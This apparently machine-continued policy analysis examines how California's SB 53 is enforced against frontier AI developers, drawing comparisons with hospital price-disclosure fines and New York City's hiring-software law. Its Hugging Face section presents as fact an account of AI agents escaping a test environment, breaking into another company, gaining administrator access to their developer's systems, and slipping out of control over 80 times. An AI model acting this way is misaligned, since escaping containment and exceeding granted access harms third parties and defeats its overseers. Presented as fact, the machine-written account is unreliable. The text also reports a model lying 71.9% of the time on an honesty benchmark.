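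All five companies had a published safety framework by the time SB 53 took effect. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table lists the document in force shortly before then, so an auditor should ask each of them which document it now treats as its legal framework. The answer can change the result of the audit, as it does for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Model Republic complains that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. This probably didn't trigger SB 53's rule on changes, because the commitment was in the voluntary document. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index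 Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to restore the commitment, but credited it with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits.

The voluntary policy also has the better record of changes. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2. The binding framework has a changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can check the changelog only if they find copies that someone else saved.

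The Midas Project's September question also applies to Anthropic, whose compliance framework includes loss of control and a tiered system for evaluating models. An auditor would need to check Anthropic's system cards for those tiers before treating OpenAI's omission as unusual.

**Google DeepMind.** Google's defence of its updated Deep Think mode depends on the claim that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. A week after launching the mode, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Model Republic suggests that Deep Think may have run on this newer model from the start. If so, and if the model was above the computing threshold, its transparency report was a week late. The timing is suggestive, but only Google's technical records could show which model customers were using.

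The Midas Project's 2026 review covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI but contains no complaint about Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta complied, because perhaps nobody checked its documents as closely. An auditor would need to build the same table of commitments for Meta before comparing it with the other four.

**xAI.** In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. This was the most testable promise any of the five companies made. According to Model Republic, a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The release came before SB 53 took effect, so it can't have broken the law. If xAI did the same today with that promise still in its framework, an outsider could document the breach by rerunning the benchmark. The dispute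 would again be about an exception the company had not written down.

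## What makes disclosers comply, and what that means for AI law

Catching a broken promise does little good if the company loses nothing by breaking it. Organisations also break rules they misunderstand or find hard to follow, and in those cases a clearer rule may do more than a bigger penalty. The hospital price rule offers the best evidence on both penalties and clearer rules, because several groups measured compliance while the government changed the fines, the file format and the amount of checking.

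### Fines, formats and warnings at American hospitals

A Johns Hopkins study of 3,558 general hospitals found that 55% were not following the price disclosure rule in the first five months of 2021 (*55% of hospitals fail to comply with price disclosure rules, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). By June 2026, CMS had notified more than 500 hospitals of violations found in reviews since April (Slater, *CMS, HHS Demand that Hospitals Post Prices or Face Penalties*, 2026). The table shows the main changes to the rule alongside the share of hospitals that each group judged compliant.

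| Year | Changes in rules and enforcement | PatientRightsAdvocate.org | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Rule takes effect, with fines of up to $300 a day | 5.6% | Johns Hopkins 45%; CMS 27% |
| 2022 | Maximum fine rises to about $2 million a year | 14.3%, then 16.0% | CMS 70% |
| 2023 | No major change | 24.5%, then 36.0% | Inspector general 54% |
| 2024 | Hospitals must post a text file giving the price file's address (January) and use a standard template (July) | 34.5%, then 21.1% | |
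| 2026 | New required data and an attestation, enforced from April; over 500 hospitals warned by June | 49.4% | |

The groups used different checklists, so changes within a column are more informative than differences between columns. Even within the patient group's column, the fall in late 2024 came after the test became stricter.

The best evidence that fines matter comes from 2022, when the maximum rose from $300 to $5,500 a day for the largest hospitals. CMS's own compliance figure went from 27% to 70%, and the patient group's rate nearly tripled between July 2021 and August 2022. But hospitals had also had another year to prepare their files, and some would have complied late whatever the fine. A researcher could test whether the threat of fines drove the rise by comparing hospitals of different sizes, because the higher maximum applies per bed and hospitals with 30 beds or fewer still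 faced about $300 a day. If it did, compliance should have improved more at large hospitals than at small ones.

A higher maximum penalty can't explain the rise from 21.1% in late 2024 to 49.4% in September 2026, because the maximum hardly changed. More checking explains some of it. If all 500 hospitals that CMS warned in the spring of 2026 had then complied, the national rate would have risen by about nine percentage points (500 of the 5,879 hospitals on the inspector general's list), compared with the 28-point rise in the group's rate. The total effect of enforcement could be larger, because CMS had also sent warnings before April and some hospitals may have fixed their files after hearing about warnings to others.

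The patient group attributes most of the improvement to clearer technical guidance, and the pattern of improvement supports this. Hospitals got much better at following the file format, which CMS had specified closely, but hardly any better at posting prices in dollars, which the rule lets them avoid when a contract sets the price by formula. However, CMS's automated checks also focus on format, so hospitals may have fixed what they expected the agency to notice. A precise rule is easier both to follow and to enforce, and the hospital figures aren't enough to fully separate the two effects.

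### The expected fine

CMS has fined few hospitals. A working figure of 28 fines in the five and a half years to June 2026 comes to about five a year. (CMS publishes its penalty notices, so a researcher can replace this figure with a current count.) The inspector general estimated that 2,711 hospitals were breaking the rule in early 2023. If every fine were the maximum, the expected cost of noncompliance would be:

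(5.1 fines a year / 2,711 hospitals) × $2,000,000 ≈ $3,800 a year

Given the inspector general's margin of error, the figure is between about $3,100 and $4,700. Doubling the number of fines would raise it only to about $7,500, and most hospitals are too small to face the maximum fine.

Suppose that ignoring the rule saves a hospital $50,000 a year in staff time and software. For expected fines to offset that saving, CMS would have to fine 2.5% of noncompliant hospitals the maximum amount each year. That is about 68 hospitals, 13 times the working figure of five. If CMS kept fining five a year, it would have to charge each of them $27 million.

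Before fining a hospital for not posting its prices, CMS sends a warning and generally gives the hospital 90 days to fix the problem. If the hospital doesn't, CMS can ask for a corrective plan, due within 45 days, and only a hospital that fails to carry out its plan risks a fine. A hospital can therefore wait for the warning and still avoid a fine by posting its prices within the 90 days.

From 2021 to 2023, CMS found violations at roughly 1,290 of the 1,746 hospitals it reviewed. Even if all 28 fines had gone to those hospitals, 98% of them would not have been fined. CMS now does at least 200 full reviews a month, enough to cover about 40% of hospitals in a year if it never reviewed the same one twice. A hospital therefore has a considerable chance of being reviewed but very little chance of being fined. Many hospitals probably comply because a warning is unwelcome and a fine could follow,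 but the threat of a fine works only while hospitals believe it. In June 2026 the health secretary and the head of CMS said in a video that the "grace period has ended".

### Following the neighbours

The Johns Hopkins study found that a hospital was 42% more likely to comply if other hospitals in its regional market did. If that figure is a relative increase in probability, a hospital with a 30% chance of complying among noncompliant neighbours would have about a 43% chance among compliant ones. Compliance was at least 75% in Indiana and Michigan and no more than 25% in Maryland and Washington. The federal rule and its fines were the same in all four states, so they can't explain the difference.

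Hospitals could have good reasons to watch whether others publish their prices. A hospital that publishes alone shows its prices to competitors and insurers and learns nothing in return, a disadvantage that shrinks as others publish. But neighbouring hospitals could also behave alike without influencing each other if they share an owner, a consultant or a state hospital association. The study found that hospitals with better information technology were more likely to comply, and the quality of that technology may also vary by region.

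Compliance at HCA Healthcare jumped between July 2023 and late 2024, probably because of decisions at its head office, so researchers can use the jump to test whether hospitals influence their neighbours' compliance. If they do, independent hospitals near HCA's should have improved more over that period than similar hospitals elsewhere.

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than hospitals, and the developers read each other's documents. Goodwin expects them to copy each other's training-data summaries. If they do, the first documents a regulator accepts will set the standard, and challenging one prominent, vague document early could achieve more than several later fines.

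### Why complaints failed in New York

New York City relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, its law on hiring software. The state Comptroller, an elected official who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In an audit published in December 2025, the Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

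The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible, reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems. One company can have several, so this doesn't mean 17 of the 32 broke the law. The agency had not used its own formal enforcement workbook, and had not consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had violated the law.

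Complaints often failed to reach the agency. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. At that rate, if 100 applicants called with valid complaints, each about a different violation, about 25 complaints would reach the agency. If the agency then recognised violations at the rate it did in the 32 reviews, one in 17, it would act on one or two.

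Most applicants would never complain, because they don't know that software assessed them. The agency had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor a bias audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Enforcement by complaint can therefore punish the wrong companies, because critics can report an employer that posts a flawed audit but have nothing to report about one that posts nothing. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software.

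California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Fortune (2026) called the Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI a possible first test of the law. Those allegations came from comparing published documents, which outsiders could not have done for a safeguard that exists only inside the company.

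### What a million-dollar ceiling can deter

SB 53 caps penalties for large developers at $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for a large developer, that is 0.2% of revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the start of 2026, which makes the maximum penalty about one hour of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $270 million for a company of that size.

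Under the hospital rule, CMS could deter most violations by fining more hospitals, because complying probably costs most hospitals far less than $2 million a year. More enforcement alone can't do the same under SB 53. If a developer earns $5 million by releasing a model a week before its safety report is ready, it would gain $4 million even if it were sure to be fined $1 million. The state could count several violations in one release, but the law ties the size of each penalty to the severity of the violation.

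Developers also care about customers, investors and lawsuits. The five largest developers had all published a framework by the time SB 53 took effect, so the low penalty cap has not stopped companies from posting documents. The cap matters more for breaches that are burdensome to avoid and hard for outsiders to see, such as skipping a slow test or leaving a serious incident out of a report.

### The Hugging Face incident

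In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.) The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents had been looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

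State officials said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and access to five datasets falls far short of that. The one exception is for models that deceive their own developer, and breaking into another company during a hacking test doesn't clearly fit it. OpenAI also did not have to publish a transparency report, because the models were still experimental.

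The duty to follow a published framework could still apply, since a framework must cover internal use. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If any of those policies was also a commitment in its framework, the same conduct could have violated SB 53.

OpenAI itself announced the incident on 21 July. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. They may have disclosed because OpenAI had, or its announcement may have prompted them to look for breakouts.

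OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face, the victim, told it days later. Self-policed disclosure depends on the company knowing what there is to disclose, so a stricter reporting duty would not have helped before then.

### The state's investigation

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month for details of its model security and the risks its models pose, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. His office sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

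Those two numbers give a rare measurement of selective disclosure, because the investigation revealed the total number of known incidents, which no outsider could have found. At most about a third of them (27/80) were public. This isn't a compliance rate, since SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to publish any of them. The company may also have counted more minor events for investigators than for the public. But the gap shows how misleading the public record can be, even for a developer that publishes a lot.

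The state still hasn't obtained everything it wants. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort", including detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

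The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the total would be $400,000. It could instead count, for example, the number of customers misled, and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, which may matter more than the fines.

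In August, before the lawsuit, OpenAI had asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. Constantin describes it as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. A monitoring duty would address OpenAI's failure to notice its own agents' attack. But OpenAI proposed limiting serious incidents to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. According to the attorney general, OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own systems and gained administrator-level access. An incident like that could remain outside the law, although it may be a better warning that a developer is losing control than an attack on another organisation.

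### Making missing disclosures visible

A public register of covered models would remove much of the uncertainty about who has to publish. Researchers could identify missing clinical trial results because sponsors had to register the trials first. New York and Illinois plan to register large developers, but not their models. A register would have to include models from the start of training to cover a case like Hugging Face, because experimental models don't appear on any list of releases.

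Registering would add little work, since a developer already has to estimate its training compute to know whether SB 53 applies. The stronger objection is that competitors could learn from an entry that a company is training a large model and roughly when it might be ready. The state could keep entries for unreleased models confidential, publish only how many there are, and release each entry when the model launches. Officials would also need a second source, such as reports from cloud companies, to catch developers that don't register.

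A fixed location and format would cost even less. Developers could keep an index at a standard web address, like the text file that hospitals now post, listing every framework and transparency report with the model's name, the publication time and a hash of the file. The index would settle most disputes about late or silently changed documents without revealing trade secrets.

Hospitals' record suggests that a standard format alone won't improve what is disclosed. Their compliance more than doubled after late 2024, but dollar prices remained scarce. Forms encourage box-ticking, and OpenAI left the most informative parts of its EU training-data form vague. A detailed form can also go out of date. If the law named particular safety tests, developers might have to keep reporting tests that every model passes. Dates, version numbers and links don't have this problem, so the law could specify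 those and let developers choose the tests.

California would probably need new legislation even to change the disclosure format. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general write rules, but legislators removed that power and had the Department of Technology make recommendations instead. A detailed requirement is less risky in New York, because the state's new office will be able to write rules and can update the requirement.

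### Checking what companies write

**Attestation.** CMS began enforcing the hospitals' new attestation in April 2026 alongside other changes, so its separate effect is unknown. A similar duty could still help under SB 53, which excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. A named officer who had to check the facts before signing would find it harder to claim later that nobody knew. But an officer can truthfully sign a vague document, so the officer should have to attest to specific facts, for example that the developer ran every test it promised in its framework and included all the results in the report.

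**Random checks** don't depend on anyone noticing a breach. There are so few large developers that the state could check each of them, choosing which claims to examine at random. Suppose a safety report contains 40 claims about internal practices and four are false. An inspector who picks 15 at random and asks for the records has an 86% chance of finding at least one false claim. Because the company doesn't know which claims will be picked, it has a reason to get all of them right. The checks would lose much of this benefit if inspectors lacked the skill to recognise a false claim, as New York City's reviews show.

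The Gujarat pollution experiment suggests that independent assessors report more truthfully when the company they assess neither chooses nor pays them. California has so far made outside assessment of AI developers voluntary. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, creates government-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither law requires a developer to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A developer audited under SB 813 may cite the audit if someone later sues over harm, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

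OpenAI supported bills on both subjects, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. An audit costing $1 million a year would take at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, so cost is a weak objection for the companies that matter most. A shortage of qualified people is a stronger objection. An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits but delayed them to give a young industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly analysis. Outside assessors also create security risks, because each person with access to unreleased models or defensive measures is another possible source of leaks. Working at the developer's premises reduces that risk, but restrictions on taking notes or copying records can make it harder for assessors to show that a claim is false.

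**Access to unredacted documents.** SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by letting the attorney general see a full, unredacted yearly audit report on request, according to LegiPlex. The dispute over OpenAI's redacted messages shows why such a right is useful. The state can already subpoena records, but a company can contest the subpoena or answer slowly, and a model may be obsolete before officials see the records.

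Developers would object that the state might leak their trade secrets or their security measures. California has defended AB 2013, its training-data law, by arguing that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). The state couldn't use that defence for a law that gave officials everything. Such a law would need to exempt the documents from public records requests and strictly limit who could read them. Officials could inspect the most sensitive files at the company without taking copies.

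### Raising the fines

Higher fines would matter most for violations that are profitable even when the state catches them. Fines set as a percentage of revenue, like the EU's, would grow with the company. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 1047 would have based penalties on the developer's computing costs. Training a model at SB 53's threshold would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 29 days. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $139 million, and a penalty of 10% of that would be about $14 million.

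But the hospital record also shows that a high maximum fine has little effect if the regulator rarely imposes it. It can discourage disclosure if the regulator punishes only what companies admit. A developer that reports a failed test and then pays $14 million for it has a reason to run fewer tests. Larger fines would work better as penalties for hiding an incident, failing to register a model or making a false statement than for publishing an unfavourable result. They would also work better alongside random checks, because otherwise they give developers more reason to hide violations.

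### What California may do next

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53 calls the law a "critical first step". In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also argue that early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports will shape the system for years.

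The gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 known ones strongly supports the proposal on incidents. The evidence that hospitals follow their peers gives some support to setting the level of detail in frameworks early, before vague ones become normal. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

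Eight days later, California's government went further with recommendations for state-set baseline safety standards, mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state cap the use of AI to build more powerful versions of itself. The recommendations followed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, in which Newsom cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures.

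As Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, nothing in SB 53 stops a company from publishing a framework that promises almost nothing and then following it perfectly. Baseline standards would address this problem, which better disclosure can't. But the state would then have to decide what is safe enough while the technology keeps changing, which is an argument for self-policing. Setting broad requirements in law and letting an agency update the details would reduce the risk of outdated standards, although it would give the agency considerable power over developers.

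For now these are only proposals. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so one passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. The legislature could make it take effect sooner by adding an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.
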